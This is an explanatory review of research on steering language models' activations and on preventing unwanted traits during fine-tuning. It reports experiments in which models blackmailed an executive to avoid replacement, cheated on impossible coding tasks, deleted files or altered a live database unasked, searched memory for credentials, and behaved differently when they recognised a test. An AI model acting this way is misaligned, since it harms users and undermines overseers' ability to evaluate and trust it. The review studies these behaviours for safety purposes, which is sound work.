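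To illustrate a harmful edit, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. They took the average difference between A and B activations and added it to the activations of two B examples, which should make the network classify both as A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
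| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited examples now count as A, as intended, but the first does so only because of unit 3, which natural inputs never activate.

This can change the network's behavior in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network so that unit 3 also contributes to a third class, C, together with a signal from the context. The network still classifies the edited example as A when that signal is below 0.75, but as C when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, a signal below 1 would never produce C. A developer who tested the edit only in contexts with a weak signal would conclude that it was safe, and ruling out every such error would require testing every possible context.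 Grant and colleagues designed these networks by hand, so their examples show that the problem is possible, but not how often it occurs in language models.

One proposed remedy is to train the edit with a penalty for the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations that already have the desired combination of properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edit less accurate. In a small artificial task, edits that diverged more from natural activations during training were less accurate on new classes, and this divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Distance from natural activations could therefore help predict which edits will fail in new settings.

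The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. The penalty also requires natural examples of the desired combination, which a developer who wants a model to behave in a new way may not have.

### Validity decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the idea of a normal range to explain how an edit's effects change with its strength. They assume that the activations for inputs the model handles well lie in or near a limited region, and that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. They call this reliability validity, and model its average at steering strength m as

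D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the edited activation is closest to the normal region, L sets how far the strength can go beyond m₀ before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply validity then drops. These constants can differ between positive and negative strengths.

Validity then affects two quantities. Preference is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives an answer showing the concept, such as a positive restaurant review, rather than a matched answer showing the opposite. Utility is the logarithm of the odds that it gives either of these answers rather than something else, such as incoherent or off-topic text. Their formulas are:

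preference = (am + b)D(m) + c

utility = uD(m) + w

The constant a measures how well the edit lines up with the concept. The researchers also fit the constants b, c, u and w to the data. Only preference has a term that grows with m, because the edit pushes directly towards the concept. Utility changes only through the loss of validity.

As an invented example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and u = 4, with the other constants at zero.

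| Strength m | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Steering at a strength of 4 achieves no more than steering at a strength of 1 and loses four times as much utility. An operator who steers harder after a disappointing result could therefore make both the intended effect and the utility worse.

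Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. Averaged over these tasks, the preference formula explained 94 to 99% of the variation, depending on the model and method, and the utility formula explained 98 to 99%. Both formulas fit weight changes about as well as they fit steering vectors. Wolf and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning might preserve abilities better, because it need not add random noise to unrelated answers. The similar curves suggest that weight changes also do damage if a developer scales them up far enough.

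These fits are weaker evidence for the explanation than the percentages suggest. The preference formula has up to nine adjustable constants, and the researchers fitted it to existing results instead of predicting new ones. They also inferred validity from the model's performance, not from how far its activations had moved. When m₀ = 0, validity is approximately 1 − pm²/L for weak edits, so this theory also predicts a quadratic loss, and the curve's shape can't be used to tell whether random noise or leaving the normal range causes the damage.

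The analysis did lead to a better way of training steering vectors, Xu and colleagues' SPLIT, which increases preference while keeping both matched answers likely. On Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier vector. On Qwen, the improvement was only 0.01.

### Steering a few attention heads

Another way to reduce the damage is to edit a smaller part of the model. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspected that steering the residual stream harms a model's writing by also amplifying material unrelated to the trait being steered, since the stream mixes information from all earlier layers.

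Izawa and colleagues computed persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, at the output of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the same three heads in a single layer contributed most to all six traits. The researchers call them style modulation heads.

They compared places to steer by the highest average trait score each could reach while an AI judge still rated the text's coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Steering only the three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For making Qwen more humorous, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer.

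The three exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening harmful traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. Strengthening such traits by steering the heads also sometimes damaged general knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. In two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, the researchers found similar heads spread over several layers, so traits may be harder to isolate in larger models.

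Izawa and colleagues also found that the damage does not always show up on a knowledge test. When they steered Qwen's residual stream, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six traits, even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

### Steering only where a classifier finds a problem

A developer can also leave most of the text alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They compared three methods:

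- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering uses a probe to find tokens whose trait reading is below a threshold, and moves the reading of each one to a fixed target.
- Mirror steering uses the same threshold but reflects the reading across it. With a threshold of 0 and the basic setting, a reading of −3 becomes 3, a reading of −0.1 becomes 0.1, and a reading of 2 stays as it is.

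The table gives an AI judge's trait scores out of 100, with the malicious prompt in place, and the steered model's accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

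Mirror steering preserved general knowledge best and caused the least repetition in long conversations, but it also restored the least honesty and compassion. For both traits, the methods that restored more of the trait lost more on MMLU, so mirror steering's advantage on this model may come partly from making a weaker edit. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, mirror steering restored more compassion than uniform steering, 78 against 71, and still preserved the model's general abilities.

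Target steering for honesty did so badly on MMLU because the probe misclassified neutral text. On Llama, neutral text such as exam questions often had an honesty reading below the threshold, so the method treated it as dishonest and pushed it all the way to the target. Mirror steering does less damage in these cases because it moves a token only slightly if its reading is just below the threshold.

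These MMLU losses are much larger than those Izawa and colleagues found when they steered only the model's answer. The losses may be larger because Herbster and colleagues also steered the question, which could interfere with how the model understands it.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues reduce the cost of steering harmless text by fine-tuning the model before they steer it. Their method, KL-then-steer, works as follows:

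1. Take harmless requests and add a randomly chosen steering vector, at a random strength, while the model processes them.
2. Compare the model's output probabilities with those of the original, unsteered model.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. Leave out the steering vector for some of the training data, so that the model also continues to work normally without it.

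After this training, the developer can use a classifier to flag suspicious requests and steer the model only on those. If the classifier flags a harmless request, steering should do less damage than it would to the original model.

On Llama-2-chat-7B, the best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) compared with the original model. It was almost as helpful as the original on harmless requests, as measured by MT-Bench, a conversation test. Performance without steering was harder to preserve, and the researchers had to search for training settings that maintained it.

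The method also loses one advantage of inference-time edits, since switching off the steering vector no longer restores the original model. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to resist the side effects of steering could, in theory, weaken the effect of steering on any behaviour, including those that a developer may later want to change.

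## What edits to frontier models have revealed

Most of the experiments so far used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Anthropic has also steered its own most capable models during safety assessments, and describes the results in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Researchers changed one representation at a time to test whether dangerous behaviour depended on it, and never meant to deploy these edits.

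### Suppressing the representation of being tested

A safety test is only informative if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to check this by suppressing the model's representation of being tested. The researchers computed four directions, each from pairs of contrasting prompts:

- System prompts that indicate an evaluation, against system prompts that don't. Anthropic took these from work by Hua and colleagues on steering models to act as if they were deployed.
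- The same system prompts followed by a generic user message, with the activation recorded at the last token.
- A statement that the assistant is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, against a statement that it is having a conversation with a user.
- A statement that the scenario is fictional, against a statement that it is real.

They subtracted each direction at every layer, at a strength of 10% of the average activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest edit that rarely produced garbled or otherwise unusual output. As a control, they also steered with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

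The main test was an automated audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model through many scenarios and an AI judge scores the transcripts for different kinds of misbehaviour. Only the third direction made much difference. Subtracting it made the model mention evaluations less often and moderately increased its rate of misbehaviour, which was then higher than the unedited Claude Opus 4.5's but lower than the unedited Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Cooperation with users who wanted to cause harm and with harmful system prompts increased the most. Power-seeking, self-preservation and unprompted deception increased less.

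Suppression changed almost nothing in more specific tests. Three scenarios gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, and misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers subtracted. Sycophancy and cooperation with instructions to mislead a user also stayed near zero. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, so the researchers found no sign that the model had been withholding correct answers because it detected a test.

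The blackmail result is less reassuring because the edit did not fully remove the model's awareness of the test. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware in that transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Suppression nearly eliminated written mentions of testing, but the model was still fairly often aware of the test without mentioning it.

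This way of counting probably exaggerates how common test awareness was. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness on 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of transcripts from a model with no awareness at all. Still, the edited model may have recognised the test often enough to explain its good behaviour.

In open models, steering can appear to remove test awareness completely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering lowered QwQ's measured rate of test awareness from 22.9% to 0% on a set of harmful requests, and that steering in the opposite direction raised it to 54.7%. The Opus 4.6 result suggests that a model with a measured rate of zero may still represent the test, so it is worth checking the activations too.

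Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it made available only to selected partners. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the researchers used three new directions representing recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting any of them moderately increased misbehaviour, though the edited model still misbehaved less than the unedited Opus 4.6. Cooperation with harmful users again increased most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

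The rise in deception came from marginal changes in the judge's ratings, so this finding depends heavily on the judge's reliability. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later assessment, points out that Anthropic's evaluators are mostly from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic suppressed test awareness again in Claude Mythos 5. The model's *System Card* (June 2026) also reports that steering against the representation of being graded changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

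### Whether suppression reveals misbehaviour or creates it

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case it would be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the ordinary tests suggested. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. For example, an implausible request for a dangerous chemical looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If the second explanation is right, the edit caused the misbehaviour by removing a defence that the model would still have in deployment.

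The control directions make a third explanation unlikely, which is that any disturbance of this size would make the model misbehave. But they don't show which of Anthropic's two explanations is right, because a direction about trains has little to do with suspicion. A closer control would be a direction for distrusting a user in situations that don't resemble tests. If subtracting that direction increased cooperation with misuse by the same amount, a loss of suspicion could explain the result without assuming that the model behaves differently in tests and deployment.

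The edit also changes activations when the model does not represent a test, because it subtracts the same amount on every turn. In Anthropic's ordinary audits of Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of test awareness, 7.6% showed some and the rest were ambiguous. On most turns, subtraction would therefore push the activation past its ordinary value, to one that may represent "not a test" more strongly than real conversations do. Editing only the turns on which a probe detects awareness, as Herbster and colleagues did for dishonesty, would imitate deployment better. The model might still detect the edit, an ability that *Steering Awareness* (2025) investigates, and this could give it a new reason to suspect a test.

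*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) shows how this kind of edit can create behaviour in the open model Qwen3-32B. The experiment added a test-awareness direction, also from Hua and colleagues, while the model answered 55 safety-test prompts 500 times each. In rare cases, the model wrote about evaluation without suspecting that it was being evaluated, for instance by claiming that its task was to *administer* an evaluation. The direction apparently encoded the general topic of evaluation as well as the belief that the edit was meant to strengthen, namely that the model was being tested.

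The most informative control would use models whose behaviour in tests and in deployment is known. Researchers could train one model to behave worse outside tests and another to behave the same everywhere. Suppressing test awareness during a test should make the first model behave as it does in deployment and leave the second model's behaviour unchanged. If the second model also behaved worse, the edit would be creating misbehaviour.

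*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a known marker when it is aware of being tested. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation made the marker almost disappear on every dataset. Steering vectors were less effective than prompts. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect than stating that it was not being evaluated, possibly because a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time. The choice of contrast therefore matters a great deal, which may also explain why only one of the four directions had much effect on Opus 4.6. An edit may fail to change behaviour because the researchers chose the wrong direction.

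Unedited transcripts also suggest that test awareness does not always improve behaviour. In some audit scenarios, Mythos Preview had especially high rates of unmentioned test awareness, but its scores were not obviously different from those in other scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes transcripts in which the model's activations were read without steering. In some, the activations indicated that the model thought it was being tested, and it behaved well, while in others they indicated that it thought the test was whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. These transcripts came mostly from an early version and had already been flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

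### Why calm made one model more destructive

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions during coding work, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete, or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. Anthropic used steering to investigate the cause:

1. Find transcripts of the company's own coding sessions in which the model took such an action.
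2. Cut each transcript off just before the action.
3. Have the model continue from that point while strengthening or weakening a direction.
4. Compare how often the continuations include a destructive action, and how often the model stops to reason.

Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and reason, and more likely to act destructively. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did perfectionist, cautious and analytical persona vectors. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which usually leads it to consider the risks.

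The reported effects are differences between the results of strengthening a direction and weakening it. They show which way each direction pushes the model, but not how much of the difference comes from adding calm and how much from removing it.

These experiments provide better evidence than the test-awareness experiments that steering revealed something about the unedited model. The researchers compared unedited turns just before a destructive action with turns just before the model stopped to reason in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher before destructive actions, and readings for negative emotions and careful traits were lower. Steering therefore seems to have exaggerated an existing pattern. If steering had only disturbed the model in a general way, positive and negative emotions would also have been unlikely to have opposite effects.

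Calm had the opposite effect on safety in an earlier model. Sofroniew and colleagues steered a preliminary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used a preliminary version because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. They also gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, including adding up a long list of numbers impossibly fast. The table shows the results for the blackmail scenario and the list task with steering at 5% of the typical activation length.

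| Edit | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The pattern held across seven impossible coding tasks, where the rate of cheating rose from about 5% under strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% under equally strong steering towards it. Transcripts from the unedited model also supported the blackmail result. Across six versions of the scenario, the model tended to blackmail more often when its "desperate" reading was higher.

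Increasing calm made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail or cheat, while increasing similar emotions made Mythos Preview more destructive in coding sessions. The experiments differed in both model and task, so they can't establish which difference caused the opposite effects. Calm may have relieved the pressure that led Sonnet 4.5 to reason its way to blackmail, but may have worsened Mythos Preview's tendency to act without enough reasoning. A developer who had tested calm only on blackmail and cheating could reasonably have concluded that it was safe and missed the damage in coding sessions.

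Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. One user was afraid to paint disasters because they believed their paintings predicted the future. The unedited model politely disagreed and suggested ways to test the belief. When steered towards "loving", the model called the ability a gift and suggested painting more hopeful scenes.

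### When a stronger edit reverses the effect

The effects of some of these edits reversed at higher strengths. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards anger raised the blackmail rate until the strength reached about 2.5% of the typical activation length, and then the rate fell. At 10%, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. Strong steering against calm often had a similar result. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have wrongly concluded that stronger steering made the model safer.

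Strengthening a direction linked to unsafe behaviour sometimes made Mythos Preview safer. During one coding session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic steered it with a sparse autoencoder direction that is active on unsafe and risky code. Weakening the direction reduced the searching because the model continued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

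Anthropic's explanation is that the direction represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so a small push makes the model more likely to consider the action, while a larger one makes it refuse. The ten emotion directions most similar to it were all negative and intense, but the similarity was weak. The closest three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine of only 0.13 with it. The reversal appeared at strengths well below those that make the output incoherent, so general damage to the model probably didn't cause it.

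Reversals like this are a problem for any forecast that assumes a steady trend. Suppose the model searches for credentials in 60% of attempts without an edit, and in 20% after an edit that weakens or strengthens the direction by 1. A straight line fitted to these three results has a slope of zero, so the method that Ong and colleagues used for their cross-effect matrix would record no effect, even though both edits cut the behaviour by two thirds.

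Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual directions in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The steering experiments on Mythos Preview used early versions, so the same edits might affect the final model differently.

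## Adding an unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples of one task can make it misbehave in others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, and the share rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

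Inference-time steering can suppress such behaviour in the finished model, but the weights still encode it. Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't come to encode the behaviour in the first place.

### How far bad behaviour spreads

Bad behaviour trained in one domain spreads to others in a fairly regular way. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in other domains, such as cooking and home repairs. After they transformed the rates of the behaviour to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the rate outside the training domain rose with the rate inside it along nearly the same straight line for all the models.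 For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. It was less accurate for models left out of the fit, typically accounting for 67% of the variation in unsafe behaviour.

Common ways of restraining training, such as a lower learning rate or a penalty on large weights, mostly reduced the behaviour's spread beyond the training domain by making the model learn less of it within that domain. A defence that lets developers keep what is useful in the data has to reduce the spread by more than it reduces the learning.

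### How adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it

Preventative steering works as follows:

1. Compute a persona vector v for the unwanted trait from the original model's activations.
2. During fine-tuning, add the vector to the activations while the model processes each training example, so that h becomes h + αv.
3. Adjust the weights as usual to make the training answers more likely, keeping v fixed.
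4. When training ends, stop adding the vector and deploy the model without it.

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers.

As a simplified example, suppose the training answers are most likely when the trait reading is 1, the original model's reading is 0, and the loss is ½(1 − reading)². Adding the vector at strength α raises the reading by α, and training then moves the model's own reading until the total is 1.

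| Vector strength | Loss before training | Initial push on the trait | Model's own reading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

At a strength of 1, the vector supplies as much of the trait as the training data require, so the model doesn't need to learn it. At a strength of 2, the vector supplies too much, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights to cancel the excess. When the developer then removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning.

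### Results on new facts and bad advice

Anthropic's original work on persona vectors found that preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits during fine-tuning on data that normally produce them, with little loss of general knowledge. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, then applied it to the common task of teaching a model new facts. A true fact the model has never seen looks much like a made-up one, so training on new facts could also teach the model to state things it doesn't know.

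In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 events from after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 different question-and-answer conversations. The model was then tested on these facts with new questions, and its tendency to hallucinate was scored separately. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also increased hallucination. Preventative steering and inference-time steering could each bring hallucination back to its original level. At the strength needed to do this, preventative steering gave 79% accuracy on the new facts and left general knowledge intact. Inference-time steering gave 37% accuracy and also reduced general knowledge.

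Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, which does not normally increase any of the traits. Adding the sycophancy or hallucination vector lowered that trait from its ordinary level to about zero, and general knowledge barely changed. We would expect this from the simplified example, because when the training answers require no extra trait, any vector adds too much of it and training adjusts the weights to compensate.

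Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested this method against emergent misalignment in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without adding an "evil" vector. They measured broad misalignment on general questions and narrow misalignment on new questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with each entry based on one training run.

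| Training data | Broad, plain training | Broad, with vector | Narrow, plain training | Narrow, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

On average, the vector cut broad misalignment by 96.6%, and the models' answers were also more coherent. On insecure code, the model still learned as much from the data, so the vector did more than weaken training. On the other three datasets, the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. This helps if the bad answers are mistakes in otherwise useful data, but it is a drawback if the developer wants the narrow behaviour, for instance to produce flawed advice for testing a detector.

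### How the gradient changes sign

In the simplified example, the vector may work by leaving nothing to learn or by making training push against the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this push in real models. Its main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers and used an AI judge to score the result for evil from 0 to 100. The model trained without the vector scored 91.7. Adding the evil vector at one layer during training reduced the score to 33.3 at a strength of 2, and to 2.8 at a strength of 9.

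The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if an activation moved slightly in any direction. Training follows the gradient downhill, so the negative gradient is the direction in which training pushes the activation. Grant and colleagues computed the cosine between this push and the evil vector:

C = cos(−gradient, v)

C is positive when training pushes the model towards evil and negative when it pushes the model away. Before any training, the average C was 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with the vector at a strength of 2, so adding the vector reversed the sign. Both values are small because an activation has thousands of dimensions and most of the gradient points in other directions.

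The reversal is closely tied to the loss. Because the method adds αv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dα = Σ gradientₜ · v

where L is the loss and the sum covers all tokens t. As long as a stronger vector lowers the loss, the total push is towards the trait. Past the strength with the lowest loss, the push is away from it. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and C changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75.

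The evil score was still 63.3 at a strength of 1, and it kept falling at strengths where the vector made the training answers harder to predict. At a strength of 2, the loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without the vector. This suggests that the method doesn't work only by leaving the model nothing to learn, because then a strength near 0.75 should have protected best. The trained models also fit the second explanation. With the vector removed, the protected model's activations measured lower for evil than the original model's, while training without the vector had raised that measure.

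To test whether the sign of the push matters, Grant and colleagues left out the steering vector and altered only the gradient, at every layer and token, during one pass through the data. They made the gradient's component along a chosen direction always point away from the trait, always point towards it, or equal zero. The table gives the resulting evil scores.

| Gradient along the chosen direction | Evil data, evil direction | Evil data, random direction | Harmless data, evil direction |
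|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Always away | 0.5 | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| Always towards | 96.1 | 91.8 | 97.7 |
| Zero | 89.6 | 90.2 | 0.0 |

The direction of the push can therefore determine whether the model learns the trait. Pushing a model towards evil made it evil even when it was training on harmless answers. This also made its output less coherent, and continuing for longer made the output meaningless.

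In the last row, the model became almost as evil as before even with no push along the evil direction, so it must have learned the trait in other ways. When Grant and colleagues also set the component to zero during preventative steering, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so the reversal accounts for only part of the protection.

A larger reversal does not mean better protection. The sign became or stayed negative for six traits on Qwen2.5-7B and for evil on three other models. But with the hallucination vector at a strength of 9, a large reversal lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi returned hallucination to its original level, but they added the vector at every layer, and their data contained new facts rather than answers chosen because they were made up.

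### Forecasting which vectors will protect

The gradient can still help a developer choose a vector, because measuring it requires no training. For example, Grant and colleagues found that at a strength of 5, the evil vector made training push strongly away from both evil and sycophancy. The sycophancy vector made training push strongly away from sycophancy, but it still pushed towards evil. This implies that the evil vector should protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

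Fine-tuning confirmed both predictions. At the same strength, the evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector reduced evil from 91.7 to 81.4. As with the side effects of inference-time steering, the effect of one trait on the other depended on which one the researchers steered. The cosine between the two vectors could not have predicted this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

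On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the measurement also indicated a case where preventative steering would do little. Plain training on made-up answers already pushed the model slightly away from the hallucination vector, so there was nothing to reverse, and steering lowered hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5. With a pirate-speech trait, steering did reverse the sign of the push, and the trait fell from 95.2 to 2.5. The hallucination result on Qwen2.5-7B shows that a favourable gradient does not guarantee that steering will work, so a developer would still have to test the trained model.

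Adding a random vector during fine-tuning does not protect the model against learning to be evil. A random vector as long as the evil vector left 98% of the evil that plain training produced, and a sycophancy vector of the same length left 95%. Any added vector makes training push back along that vector's direction, but training was not pushing the model towards the trait along the random direction, so there was no such push to reverse. This result also counts against a simpler account of the method, in which the model learns to be evil only when it detects an unusual disturbance, because a random vector should then have worked too.

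### Comparison with inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the training prompt, for example by instructing the model to be malicious, so it needs no access to activations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has started using it to train its commercial models, after finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. They write that preventative steering is not commonly used in commercial training.

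Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at settings that gave similar protection. For inoculation, they drew one of three evil prompts at random for each training example. The first two rows of the table describe the model before fine-tuning, and the other rows describe it afterward.

| | Plain training | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on evil answers | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
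| Push along the evil direction (C) | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Change in the model's own evil reading | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

Inoculation made the evil answers easier to predict and reduced the gradient's push along the evil direction almost to zero. This fits the idea that the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, so the model has less to learn from them. But setting this push to zero did not protect the model in the forced-gradient test, so inoculation must work mainly in some other way. Removing the push during inoculation also did not change how well inoculation protected the model.

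The methods differ more when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model that scored 91.7 for evil and trained it again on evil answers. Preventative steering left its score 61 points lower than plain training did, while the score with inoculation differed by only 0.7 points. When the existing trait was milder, a single fixed prompt removed more of it, but still much less than the vector did. A model that already gives evil answers predicts the training data well without a prompt, so adding one changes little. A strong vector still pushes the model past the level of evil in the data, so the weights have to change to compensate.

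Inoculation prevented a new trait much better with fewer prompts. The evil score was 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. Prompts about other topics generally gave little protection. Some sycophancy prompts did protect, but evil scores with them ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. Kaczér and colleagues found that a single prompt was much less effective than the vector on a model with 7 billion parameters, but worked on one with 32 billion.

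The prompt also has to bring out the trait, which is difficult if safety training has taught the model to refuse. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three traits that are hard to bring out by prompting, including hate speech and a cipher that the model did not know. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked well in two of the three cases. Across all nine of the paper's experiments, neither method was clearly better, because whichever suppressed more of the unwanted trait also tended to retain less of the wanted one.

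### What else the model fails to learn

To measure how much each defence interferes with harmless learning, Grant and colleagues put all the evil answers in capital letters. An ideal defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming evil. With plain training, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers to new questions were capitals. The figure was 50.8% with preventative steering at a strength of 2, even though capital letters played no part in computing the vector, and 54.8% with three inoculation prompts. The researchers chose these two settings to interfere with harmless learning by nearly the same amount.

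Stronger protection against the unwanted trait also blocked more of the useful learning. Raising the vector's strength from 2 to 3 lowered the evil score from 32.5 to 18.4 on one set of questions, but it also reduced capitals from 57.9% to 11.5%. A single evil prompt almost eliminated both evil and capitals. A developer who judged either method only by the unwanted trait would choose a setting that also blocked most of the useful learning.

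How much adding the vector also suppresses a harmless trait depends on which two traits the model is learning together. When the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters and the harmless one was answering in Spanish, adding a vector for capitals at a strength of 1 removed the capitals almost completely, and the model still learned to answer in Spanish. Inoculation blocked both traits at every number of prompts tried.

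Kaczér and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy when the training data was harmless. When they added the evil vector while teaching a model to answer questions in Faroese, accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 41.6% after plain training. The model also learned arithmetic with redefined operators about as well as it did without the vector. The fall in accuracy from 93% to 79% in the new-facts experiment may therefore be due to the trait Chen and Arditi chose, hallucination. Learning a new fact requires a model to state something it would previously have been unsure of, and adding the hallucination vector makes training discourage this.

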